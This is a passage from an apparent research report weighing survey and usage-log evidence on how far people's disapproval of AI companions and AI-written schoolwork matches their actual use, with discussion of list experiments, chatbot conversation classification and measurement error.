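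Lists also don't correct for self-deception, since respondents still have to count the behaviour they are hiding from themselves. An elaborate promise of secrecy may even alert respondents that the question is sensitive. Nguyen found more AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates with a list than with a direct question, but a researcher who used an indirect method told Kapoor that students can report forbidden use only if they recognise that it was forbidden.

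### How companies sort conversations

Usage logs don't depend on people remembering their AI use or being willing to admit it. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), last updated in October, analyses a sample of ChatGPT messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. Software sorts the messages by topic and by what the user is doing. "Asking" means seeking information, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something, and "expressing" means sharing views or feelings without requesting anything.

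Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, classifies whole conversations. In its June report on Claude's economic role, Anthropic (2026) sorted them into more than 30 kinds of output and labelled each conversation as work, personal or coursework. Claude does some of the sorting itself by answering a standard set of questions about every sampled conversation. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Among coursework conversations, 21% produced a document or report, 20% an explanation and 6% an academic paper.

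Software that sorts messages this way makes errors but does much better than guessing. Cheng and colleagues built a similar tool, which sorts personal questions into nine categories, and tested it against two human experts on 219 messages. It agreed with one expert 72% of the time and with the other 74%, compared with 11% for guessing. The experts agreed with each other about as often as they agreed with the software. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from messages that fit more than one category, and a better classifier could not remove it.

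Even a perfect classifier would miss what most people object to. A student whose coursework conversation ends in an academic paper might be cheating or following her teacher's instructions, which the log does not include. Companionship is just as hard to identify. A woman who asks her chatbot boyfriend what he wants to watch tonight would be classified as "asking". Neither company's logs cover dedicated companion apps, which is one reason estimates of the number of companion users conflict. The logs also omit pictures and songs made with other companies' tools.

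The companies also leave out some of their own products. OpenAI's figures cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves, and the company acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that this understates use at work and in education. Axios reported in *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) that work-related messages on these accounts declined steadily between July 2024 and December 2025. People may have been using ChatGPT more for personal matters, or the decline may be partly due to employers buying them separate accounts.

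The figures also depend on when the conversations were sampled. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% of the total on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from exam season would presumably contain far more coursework than one from August.

### Shares of messages and shares of people

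OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages involve multimedia. This is not the share of users who make pictures, because some people send far more messages than others. A single person can also distort a sample. Cheng and colleagues had to clean a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which one user had sent more than 800 nearly identical writing requests in a day.

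Reporting a use of AI as a share of messages can also hide growth. Among the 52 people who donated their histories, requests for the chatbot's judgement or decision on a personal matter remained about the same share of messages over the years. But the donors' total number of messages doubled each year, and the number of these requests more than doubled. A company that reported only the share would have shown no change in this habit, which 19 of the 52 donors said they wanted to cut back after seeing their own figures.

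### What a trustworthy comparison would need

Errors in usage figures are uneven because people who think a use of AI is wrong have the most reason to hide it. Suppose 60 of 100 people disapprove of some use of AI, and 20 of those 60 and 30 of the other 40 engage in it. If half of the disapproving users deny it and everyone else tells the truth, a survey will find that one in six disapprovers is a user, when the real figure is one in three. The survey will understate total use by only ten percentage points, but it will halve the measured gap between people's own views and their behavior.

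A good study would ask the same people whether a specific act is wrong, using that word, and whether they have done it in the past month. It would draw them at random from the whole population, so that people who never use chatbots are included. Asking the two questions weeks apart, in surveys that appear unrelated, would reduce the temptation to adjust one answer to fit the other. Bursztyn and colleagues describe follow-ups of this kind for experiments, where researchers recontact participants under a separate cover story.

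The answers about use then need checking against behaviour. Anthropic has shown that this is feasible on a large scale by linking the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to up to 20 sessions from each. But Anthropic asked about jobs, not morality, and its sample excluded infrequent users and was only 12% women. Independent researchers can instead ask people to donate their chat histories, but few finish the process. Of the 932 people who began the study by Cheng and colleagues, 139 qualified and 52 finished. Those who drop out may have the most to hide, and someone with a romantic companion on another app can donate a ChatGPT history that shows no sign of it.

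Until someone runs such a study, pollsters who report what share of disapprovers are also users could at least state how many of the rest would have to be hiding their use for the conclusion to change.

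## How far apart are disapproval and use for AI companions?

Pollsters do not seem to have published what share of the people who object to AI companions also use them, so any comparison has to start from separate polls of opinion and use. The polls of use are hard to reconcile, with recent estimates of the share of American adults who turn to AI for company or comfort ranging from 4% to 54%.

### What people object to

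*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which Pew asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% said hurt and 19% said help. The split was 36% to 17% for depression and much narrower for stress, at 29% to 22%. Around three in ten were unsure each time, and most of the rest said chatbots neither help nor hurt.

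"Hurt" is a judgement about consequences. Someone who thinks chatbots are bad for lonely people may feel sorry for the users without thinking they do anything wrong, so the answers are closer to worry than to moral disapproval. The ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected are closer to moral judgements, and they were about two points lower for romance with an AI than for emotional support from one. Pew asked about emotional support, which people mind less than romance.

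Parents are much firmer about their own children. In YouGov's June 2026 poll of 1,126 US adult citizens, 69% of parents of under-18s said they would definitely not let AI be their child's main friend or companion, and 58% said they would definitely not let AI decide what medical treatment their child receives. Parents who rule out AI as a main companion could still let their child chat with a bot.

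YouGov also surveyed 9,912 people in six markets for Star X Gen, a Tokyo media company, about "AI intimacy companions", which range from chatbots to sex dolls (Dawn, *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance*, 2026). Half of Indonesians said such companions would improve connection and sexual wellness, as did 34% of people in Hong Kong, 24% in Japan, 20% in the United States, 15% in Germany and 9% in Britain. YouGov called this a "profound ideological split" between Western and Asian markets. All three Asian markets ranked above the three Western ones, but much of the contrast comes from Indonesia. Japan was only four points above the United States, which was eleven points above Britain.

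The six-market questions are also a weak measure of disapproval. A German who expects nothing good from AI intimacy may not mind if other people use it. The question about dolls was more personal. Of all respondents, 59% said they would not consider using one and 17% said they would, but the refusals could reflect distaste rather than moral disapproval.

A similar contrast appears within the United States. Asian adults (again only English speakers) were the only racial or ethnic group in Pew's survey to lean positive. Among them, 37% said that chatbots help lonely people and 25% said that they hurt them, compared with 16% and 43% of white adults.

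### Why one survey counts 27% and another 4%

The 27% comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The Center commissioned YouGov to interview more than 4,000 internet-using adults in May 2026, and classed 27% of them as "AI companion users". These were people who used AI chatbots and had turned to one in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusement, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations they might face, or romantic chat.

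The first purpose on that list is broad enough to include a great many people. Shimabukuro (2026), in a critique written with the help of the chatbot Claude, points out that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about your cat would count. One person the Center counted as a companion user wrote of AI, "The idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me."

In Pew Research Center's February survey, which asked about each purpose separately, 10% of adults said they ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 4% for companionship, and 25% for fun or entertainment (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

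Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Center's survey, published the share of companion users who ticked each purpose. Multiplying each share by 27% gives a rough figure for all internet-using adults.

| Purpose, past six months (Rainie and Husser) | Share of companion users | Share of internet-using adults | Nearest item in Pew's survey (ever use, all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 66% | 18% | Fun or entertainment, 25% |
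| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% | Emotional support or advice, 10% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% | None |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% | Companionship, 4% |
| Role-play | 17% | 5% | None |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% | None |

The two surveys nearly agree on each item, even though Pew asked all adults about any use and the Center asked internet users about the past six months. Pew's total would also be similar to the Center's if Pew counted use for fun. The share of adults who use chatbots for fun, emotional support or companionship would be at least 25%, if everyone in the smaller groups were also in the largest, and at most 39%, if nobody were in more than one group. The Center's 27% is near the bottom of that range.

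The Center did not publish how many of its companion users selected only amusement, but it can't be more than 62%, because 38% sought advice on personal matters. The share of internet-using adults who have used AI for something more personal than amusement is therefore between 10% and 27%. The companion users also include infrequent users, with about 8% opening a chatbot only a few times a year. Of these, 76% had used one for entertainment and 4% to discuss their feelings.

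Question wording also affects how many people seem to have an AI friend. When Rainie and Husser asked the 1,000 companion users whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes. When the same people were asked to describe the relationship, only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante", and 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. The 31% and 17% correspond to about 8% and 5% of internet-using adults. YouGov's own June poll found that 10% of Americans say they have an ongoing personal friendship with a chatbot.

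Differences in definition alone cannot explain one high estimate. OPEN MINDS's *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of the 507 adults in a December 2025 George Mason University survey said they use chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. Two months later, only 49% of adults told Pew that they use chatbots for anything. The George Mason survey was nominally representative of the country, but its respondents must have included a far larger share of chatbot users than Pew's.

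### The gap under a narrow and a broad definition

Whether Americans use AI companions more than their opinions would suggest depends on which of these counts goes into the comparison.

| What counts as use | Share who do it | Closest opinion | Overlap the totals allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 4% of adults | Chatbots hurt lonely people 39%, help them 19% | 0% to 4% |
| Emotional support or advice | 10% of adults | Chatbots hurt stressed people 29%, help them 22% | 0% to 10% |
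| Any of the Center's seven purposes | 27% of internet-using adults | No matching question; hurt lonely people 39%, help them 19% | 0% to 27% |

On the narrow definition, there is no sign of a gap. More Americans think chatbots help lonely people (19%) than use them for companionship (4%). The totals alone would prove that someone both sees harm and uses chatbots this way only if more than 61% of adults were users. Romantic use is also in line with opinion, since about 2% of internet-using adults have had a romantic chat with AI and people rate such relationships near the bottom of the scale.

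Under-reporting could hardly reverse this result. In a YouGov survey, 9% of Americans, and 28% of those who use AI several times a day, said they had concealed how much they use it from a partner or family member. But even if three out of four people who use chatbots for companionship denied it to Pew, the true share would be 16%, still below the 19% who think chatbots help lonely people.

The apparent gap on the broad definition, 27% against 19%, is unfair because it compares people who had ChatGPT write something silly with opinions about lonely people. By Ajzen and Fishbein's standard, a fair test would need a poll on whether it is wrong to amuse oneself with a chatbot, and probably few people would say it is.

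### Chat logs and companion apps

Companionship seems even rarer in chat logs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite a 2025 analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing. Some of the 1.9% must come from people asking how to handle a human partner, so the share in which the chatbot is the companion may be smaller. But small talk and role-play may have been counted in other categories.

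The 1.9% share of personal messages is compatible with Pew's finding that 10% of adults get emotional support from chatbots. Those adults make up about a fifth of chatbot users. If they each send as many messages as other users and account for all of the 1.9%, roughly one in eleven of their messages is personal. The calculation is approximate because Pew's respondents use many chatbots besides ChatGPT, but it suggests that most people who get emotional support from a chatbot use it mostly for other things.

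Dedicated companion apps have far fewer adult users than general-purpose chatbots. Of the Center's companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. Only 1% used Character.AI more than any other chatbot. The 8% is equivalent to about 2% of internet-using adults, or roughly five million people. That figure must include nearly all adult Character.AI users, because anyone who opened the app even for fun would have qualified as a companion user. The survey did not list rivals such as Replika, but only 2% of companion users named a chatbot that wasn't listed. Even if all of those were companion apps, the total would be under 3% of internet-using adults.

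People who use such apps may understate how much they use them for companionship. Shimabukuro describes a Stanford study led by Diyi Yang that surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. Fewer than 12% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet more than 80% of the donated conversations involved seeking emotional or social support. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a person can come for entertainment and end up talking about a bad day. The donors were also volunteers, about a fifth of those surveyed, and may have been unusually open. The 80% figure can't be applied to ChatGPT, where most people come with a task, but it is a reason to treat Pew's 4% as a minimum.

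### Do the same people object and use?

Eriksson and colleagues asked the same people for a moral rating and for their own experience, but too few had an AI partner to learn much from the comparison. The larger polls since then ask about only disapproval or only use, or publish the two separately. Kikuchi and colleagues broke down their results by age, race, gender, education and income, but not by whether the respondent uses chatbots. YouGov split its June results by how often people use AI, but not by whether they have a chatbot friend.

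Pew may already have the missing data. It drew respondents for its surveys on use and harm from the same group of volunteers, the American Trends Panel, which it recruits mainly by mailing randomly chosen addresses. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) is the questionnaire for the February survey on use, and the June survey on harm was Wave 195. Anyone who took both has said whether they use chatbots for emotional support and whether chatbots hurt people who do. Pew could match these answers without new interviews, and people would have had little reason to make them consistent after four months.

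The Center's survey is the best published evidence that individual people have mixed feelings. Among companion users, 74% expected AI to increase social isolation and loneliness, and 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after talking to it. These shares add up to 151%, so at least half of the companion users must have given both answers. Only 7% said their own chatbot makes them feel lonely at times.

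People seem to judge chatbots' effect on their own loneliness more favourably than the effect on other people's. In a survey of 496 Americans, Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) found that 10% thought chatbots had reduced their own loneliness and 5% thought chatbots had made it worse, while 45% noticed no change and 40% had never used one. This two-to-one ratio in favour of chatbots is the reverse of Pew's result when its respondents judged the effect on lonely users in general. Neither poll shows whether chatbots help lonely people, because most of Verasight's respondents were probably not using chatbots to relieve loneliness, and people may be wrong about how chatbots affect them.

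Companion users are not noticeably more hopeful about society than everyone else. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 69% of US adults expect AI to weaken the bonds between people, close to the 74% of companion users who foresee more isolation, though the questions differ. In the same survey, 65% of adults had used a chatbot in the past week, so at least 34% had used one that week while expecting AI to weaken human bonds. People can have this worry without thinking their own use is wrong. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening may believe that he uses it sensibly and that other people are at risk.

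### What the age groups show

The highest counts are for young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), which covers a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, reports that 33% of young people "said they had an AI companion". It later gives 33% as the share who had used AI as a companion, compared with 82% who had used it to look up information and 68% who had asked it for advice. The first wording suggests a lasting relationship, but the second could include people who did this only once. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the same study, puts the sample at 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, and 93% of the whole sample had a close friend in person.

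The Gallup figure is not a good guide to young Americans. Only about 20% of young people in the United States, Britain and Canada used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports that 16% of American teenagers surveyed by Pew used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Broader questions produce higher figures here too. *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (The Express Tribune, 2025) cites a finding by the charity Common Sense Media that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions. *Generation Isolation 2025* (YouthLink Scotland, 2025) reports that 39% of young people had turned to chatbots for "advice, company or support", which would include asking for help with a CV. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*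 (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that research by the youth organisation Young Life found that more than a third of young people across 11 countries had one.

For children, part of the gap is between parents' disapproval and their children's use. Shimabukuro cites a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI. More than a third of those users, or at least 29% of all the children surveyed, had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The parents who told YouGov that they would never accept AI as a child's main friend may not know about such conversations, or may see them as much less than friendship.

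Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic age group and also the heaviest users on several measures. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that they are much more likely than older adults to turn to chatbots for comfort. YouGov found that 18% of adults under 30 have a friendship with a chatbot and 23% have told one something they had told nobody else. Yet 49% of them think chatbots hurt lonely people.

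| Age | Hurt lonely people | Help them | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose hurt or help | Companion users, broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 68% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 63% | 38% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 65% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 74% | 14% |

The table's data on opinions come from Kikuchi and colleagues, and its data on companion users come from Rainie and Husser. Young adults stand out mainly because they are more likely to have an opinion. Among people who had one, those under 30 were slightly less negative than those over 65. The difference was larger for stress, where 32% of the youngest group answered "hurt" and 30% answered "help", compared with 27% and 13% of the oldest. People aged 30 to 49 use AI for the Center's seven purposes as much as the youngest adults do, and they are less pessimistic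 about it.

None of this proves that young people condemn their own use of chatbots. Among under-30s, 49% see harm and 20% get emotional support from chatbots, but the two groups might not overlap at all. If seeing harm made no difference to use, about 10% would be in both groups. If it discouraged use as strongly as the average correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour implies, about 2% would. So between one in twelve and one in two of the young adults who get emotional support from chatbots may think that chatbots hurt lonely people, though some of them are probably not lonely themselves.

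## How far apart are disapproval and use for AI-written schoolwork?

In a poll, 94% of British undergraduates said they used AI to help with assessed work. That help could mean asking a chatbot to explain a theory, asking it to improve a draft essay, or handing in an essay it wrote as their own. People judge these three acts very differently, and students do them at very different rates, so assuming that all 94% hand in chatbot essays exaggerates the gap between what people condemn and what students do.

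### What students use AI for

The 94% comes from HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey* (2026), a poll of full-time undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* breaks the answers down by task. Students most often use AI to explain concepts (61%), summarise articles (49%) or suggest research ideas (40%). A quarter edit AI-generated text before submitting it, 17% edit it with a digital tool, and 12% put it directly into assessed work.

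That 12% is four times the share in 2024. It probably leaves out some students who didn't admit it and may include others who quoted a chatbot openly in a course that allows it.

Other surveys find less use. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) reports that 32% of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities said they did not use AI for their studies. HEPI may have found more use because its students chose from a list of specific uses, which may have reminded them of things they would not otherwise have counted.

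American teenagers follow a similar order. In a Pew survey from autumn 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*), 48% of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot to help research a topic for school, 43% to help solve a maths problem and 35% to help edit something they had written. Only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 teenagers, found that 70% were using AI tools for schoolwork by spring 2026. Of those users, 77% used AI for help without getting a direct answer, such as brainstorming or feedback, and 63% got an answer from it in some form. That 63% includes the 25% of users (about 18% of all teenagers) who handed in the answer unchanged. Their answers presumably include sums and worksheet questions as well as essays.

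### What students, parents and teachers accept

The clearest figures on what teenagers accept date from autumn 2024. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* reports that 54% thought it acceptable to research new topics with ChatGPT and 9% thought it unacceptable. For solving maths problems, the figures were 29% and 28%, and for writing essays, 18% and 42%. About a fifth of teenagers had not heard of ChatGPT, so just over half of those who had thought it unacceptable for writing essays.

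Students also disagree about where cheating begins. In a December 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND, 45% of students said that getting direct answers to homework from AI was cheating, but most did not consider many other common uses cheating, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

Pollsters have asked the general public much less about AI and schoolwork. The closest substitute is a question McClain and colleagues asked parents: 58% would be OK with their teenager getting help with schoolwork from a chatbot, 23% would not, and 15% were unsure. "Help" could mean any of the three acts, and parents who had tutoring in mind may have answered differently from those who imagined the chatbot writing the assignment.

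Teachers' views are harder to find. Denkin (2024), in *On Perception of Prevalence of Cheating and Usage of Generative AI*, surveyed the staff of one information technology department in Uppsala, Sweden. Most did not equate using AI with cheating, though they strongly believed cheating was increasing. Teachers of computing may be more relaxed about AI than teachers of literature, and the survey is now old.

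*Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that among computing students, 65% in high school, 59% in college and 43% in university thought it ethical to generate small parts of an assignment automatically. About three-quarters of the high school students reported having used AI inappropriately at some point, as did 34% of the college students and 49% of the university students. The university students were the strictest but reported more misuse than the college students, so at least in this sample, stricter views did not reliably go with less misuse.

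### Disapproval where the rules allow AI

People might object to AI-written coursework only because it breaks a rule. Lavik, Ness and colleagues (2026) tested students' views with a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several details of imaginary cases and measure how much each detail changes people's judgement. Students at the University of Bergen in Norway read up to three descriptions of a student who had submitted a compulsory assignment. The descriptions varied in the student's sex, age and subject, and in whether the student had used no AI, used it to improve the structure of the text, or used it to generate the answer automatically. Every description said that the course allowed AI as long as students made clear how they had used it.

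Respondents rated their support for the student's choice from 1 to 5. Support was highest for using no AI, moderate for using it to help with structure, and lowest for using it to generate the answer. The course allowed AI in every case, so respondents can't have been objecting simply to the use of a forbidden tool. However, the descriptions did not include whether the student had disclosed the AI use, and some respondents may have assumed that a student who generated a whole answer would not disclose it.

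Lavik and colleagues conclude that students take a principled stand on academic integrity, which may be too generous. The 426 participants were volunteers, and 57% came from the humanities faculty, where essays matter most. Support for a student's choice is also a weaker measure than a judgement of right and wrong, because someone might support the student who avoids AI just for making the effort.

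The same survey asked participants about their own use of AI. About 53% had used it for writing support, 46% had used it to understand course material, and 14% had completed assignments with it. Completing assignments, the use they supported least, was also much less common than the other two.

| Act | Views | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Getting explanations or doing research | 54% of US teenagers accept research with ChatGPT, 9% do not (2024) | 48% of US teenagers (2025); 61% of UK undergraduates have concepts explained (2026) |
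| Getting help with a draft | Moderate support among Bergen students for help with structure (2025) | 35% of US teenagers get help with editing (2025); 53% of Bergen participants get writing support (2025) |
| Handing in AI text or answers | 18% of US teenagers accept essay-writing with ChatGPT, 42% do not (2024); least support among Bergen students (2025) | 12% of UK undergraduates (2026); about 18% of US teenagers use answers as they are (2026) |

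The share of teenagers who hand in AI-written work is no larger than the share who accepted the practice two years earlier, so the totals do not prove that any of those who condemn it also do it. Still, 59% of teenagers in McClain and colleagues' survey said that students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, as did 76% of those who used chatbots for schoolwork themselves.

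### Three attempts to count the cheats

Researchers in three countries have used indirect methods to try to get past students' reluctance to admit using AI for schoolwork. At least two of the studies used a list experiment, in which students report only how many statements on a list are true of them.

In the largest study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Igor Chirikov, René Kizilcec and colleagues used a survey of more than 95,000 undergraduates at 20 public research universities in the United States. Kapoor reports that about two-thirds of the students used generative AI and that at least 9% of those users had cheated with it. The figure was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users.

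*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) estimated that 21.9% of undergraduates in Britain had used AI to cheat on an assessment in the previous 12 months, but only 8.9% admitted it when asked directly. The earliest of the three studies, *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024), dates from May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch. It describes its list-based estimate as almost three times the direct one. Newton gives that study's figures as 23.7% and 9.6%, which is closer to two and a half times.

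| | United States | United Kingdom | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | Spring 2024 | August 2024 | May 2023 |
| Students | 95,000 at 20 universities | 1,256 from an online panel | 1,386 at one university |
| What counted | Submitting AI content as one's own, knowing it might not be allowed | "Cheating" with AI in the past 12 months | "Cheating" with ChatGPT, at any time |
| Estimate, AI users | At least 9% | 26.4% | Not available |
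| Estimate, all students | About 6%, if non-users did not cheat with AI | 21.9% | 23.7% |

The American and British figures describe nearly the same period, so timing explains little of the difference between them. The questions explain more, because the American study asked about a specific act. Chan and Brownell (2026) point out in *Why timing matters for research into students' GenAI misuse* that the American study's question would miss students who used AI to answer multiple-choice questions, which are common in biology. They suspect that this is why only 5% of biology students appeared to cheat. This matters for counting all cheating with AI, but the narrow question is better for measuring AI-written work.

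Newton let students decide for themselves what counted as cheating, and their definitions varied widely. When he asked some of them to describe what they had done, 29 of 178 comments described having AI write the main content, and 44 described getting help with planning or getting started. One student who had used AI to turn research notes into first drafts called it cheating "by technicality", and another who had only asked questions when stuck also called it cheating. A third, who had ChatGPT write an essay plan, said it was not cheating. The 21.9% is therefore an estimate of how many students believe they cheated, and many of them may have done nothing a teacher would punish.

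Uncertainty, rather than denial, may also account for much of the gap between Newton's two methods. His direct question let students answer that they had used AI but did not know if it was cheating, and 9.4% did. The list had no such option, so unsure students had to decide whether the statement was true of them. Counting the 9.4% as cheating would raise the direct figure to 18.3%, close to the list estimate.

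Chance is another possibility. The British estimate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 9% to 35%. The lower end is nearly the same as the figure from direct questioning. Newton gave both groups seven possible answers, by merging "0" with "7" for the group with the longer list, so that students who picked a number at random would not inflate the estimate. In the Vietnamese study, students with the longer list could presumably choose a higher number than the others, so random answers would have inflated that estimate.

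Fear probably mattered in Vietnam too. The university warned students every semester that a second offence could mean expulsion, and the survey reached them through their own schools' management systems. Newton's participants answered anonymously on a commercial platform and still admitted far less when he asked them directly, which suggests that either anonymity did not reassure them or the two methods measured different things.

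Chirikov told Kapoor that the American figure was conservative and that the survey already felt "from a past life". In 2024, almost 40% of students in the survey used generative AI at least monthly. In spring 2026, 84% of students at one unnamed US university used it at least weekly, according to a summary by levon003 (2026), in *Research paper*. If frequent use leads students to cheat, cheating must have risen steeply. For example, if a tenth of students used AI daily in 2024, half do now, and 26% of daily users cheated in both periods, then daily users who cheat would have risen from 2.6% to 13% of all students. But Chirikov does not know whether frequent use causes cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more. In the second case, the new daily users would be more honest than the old ones, and the 26% rate would fall.

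Grades provide some evidence that does not depend on students reporting their own AI use. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades* describes another study by Chirikov, which linked rising grades to courses heavy in writing and coding and found that homework, not exams, drove the rise. This suggests that AI was doing students' work, although grades cannot show whether a teacher had allowed it.

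### Students who break their own rules

The published results of these surveys don't show how many students both condemned an act and committed it. Interviews are better at finding such students but can't show how common they are. *It's OK Because* (Kim, Toyama and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 20 undergraduates from 12 US universities about their use of AI in writing assignments. All 20 shared their chat logs, and 14 shared their course's AI policy.

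Kim and colleagues distinguish what a teacher intends, what the written policy states, what a student takes it to mean, what the student thinks is right, and what the student does. One student may break a rule in good conscience after misreading the syllabus, while another may know the rule but ignore it because they think it's silly. Neither shows a within-person gap between what they think is right and what they do.

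Most of the 23 justifications that the team collected would let a student see her use of AI as acceptable. The most common was that the assignment was busywork. Others were that no human author was harmed, that the ideas or the prompts were the student's own, that paraphrasing the output made it original, or that everyone else was doing it. A student who sincerely believes one of these is not doing something she disapproves of, even if her teacher would disapprove.

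At least four of the 20 could not convince themselves that their AI use was acceptable. One said that if a teacher banned AI, "I'm still gonna do it", then added, "I'm lying to them now, and that's wrong." Another admitted to copying a conclusion from a chatbot because they were short of time, and said, "I didn't follow my moral compass." A third set aside ethical concerns to focus on an exam. The fourth wanted to obey a teacher who had forbidden all AI use, but used it anyway and felt distressed.

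Four people are far too few to support an estimate. Kim and colleagues also invited only students who used AI for writing assignments at least sometimes, so students who disapproved and therefore abstained were unlikely to be interviewed. An hour of questions about ethics may also have led students to justifications they had never considered before. Fifteen of the 20 shifted between justifications as they talked, and some contradicted themselves. If a survey had asked these students whether their AI use was wrong, their answers might have changed within minutes.

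de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education*, surveyed 116 students in several countries about uses of AI that they thought were inappropriate or against the rules. These occurred mainly in programming assignments, routine coursework and documentation, often under time pressure and with unclear guidance. Use in quizzes and exams was rarer, and students more consistently recognised it as a violation. The survey sought out people with such experiences, so it too is silent on how common they are.

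The one sizeable measurement of students acting against their own opinion concerns a worry about harm rather than moral disapproval. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that in the RAND survey, 60% of students who used AI thought it harmed critical thinking, compared with 78% of those who did not use it. Since 62% of students used AI for homework, about 37% of all students used it while believing it was harmful in this way. The correlation between holding this belief and not using AI is only about 0.19, well below the usual 0.41. As with Pew's headline questions, though, the belief is about people in general, while the behaviour is the student's own.

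### What happens when a course bans AI

Bans seem to reduce use, judging by what students say. Students at the liberal arts college in *Generative AI in Higher Education* expected to use AI less under stricter policies, although many may not have known what the policies were. In the Times Higher Education report, 67% of students who used AI in their studies said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. Even if the other 33% would all break a ban, they would make up about 22% of all the students surveyed. Only 5.2% of habitual users admitted using AI "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was not allowed.

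These are students' own reports of what they would do or have done, and the chat logs that Kim and colleagues collected show how inaccurate even sincere answers can be. A few students said AI was acceptable as long as they did not copy and paste, but their final essays contained copied text, and two of them had not realised it.

Schools also block AI on their networks and laptops. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had run into such a block, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of all users, had switched to a personal device. Some who switched may not have broken any rule, because a school can block a chatbot on its own laptops without forbidding it at home. Only 23% of teenagers said their school banned AI, and 35% did not know or understand its rules.

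A ban can also change how openly students use AI without changing whether they use it. The student who felt distress at disobeying her teacher said all the ban was doing was "creating moral conflict". Other participants ran paraphrased AI text through detection software before submitting it, even though they considered it their own work. Even when a teacher allowed AI on the condition that students disclosed their prompts, one student handed over only the first few, for fear that the full set of about 25 screenshots would look bad. Together with the computing students who dimmed their screens, these cases make it likely that a strict rule lowers reported use more than actual use. How much more is unknown, because no study here compared students' logs in courses with and without a ban.

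### How much of the use is condemned

Roughly 25% to 54% of British undergraduates report submitting AI text directly, after editing it, or after editing it with a digital tool, depending on how much these groups overlap. The rest of the 94% who use AI on assessed work, between 40% and 69% of all undergraduates, report none of these. Most of that use is for things like explanations, summaries and ideas, which few people seem to object to.

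Among students who use AI for assessed work, 12% admit to the clearly condemned use, putting AI text straight into the work. If direct questions miss as many students as the British and Vietnamese list experiments suggest, the true share would be about 30%. Both figures include students whose teachers allowed it. Students disagree about whether editing AI text before submitting it is acceptable, and some give inconsistent answers.

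## How far apart are disapproval and use for AI-made art, music and writing?

Using AI art can mean making it, choosing it on purpose or coming across it unknowingly. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay knows who wrote it, but someone who hears a song in a café may not know that software composed and sang it, and so can't be acting against their own judgement by listening. Counts of AI-made songs on streaming services are a poor guide to any of this, because a song can be there without a single listener.

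### Liking a painting less

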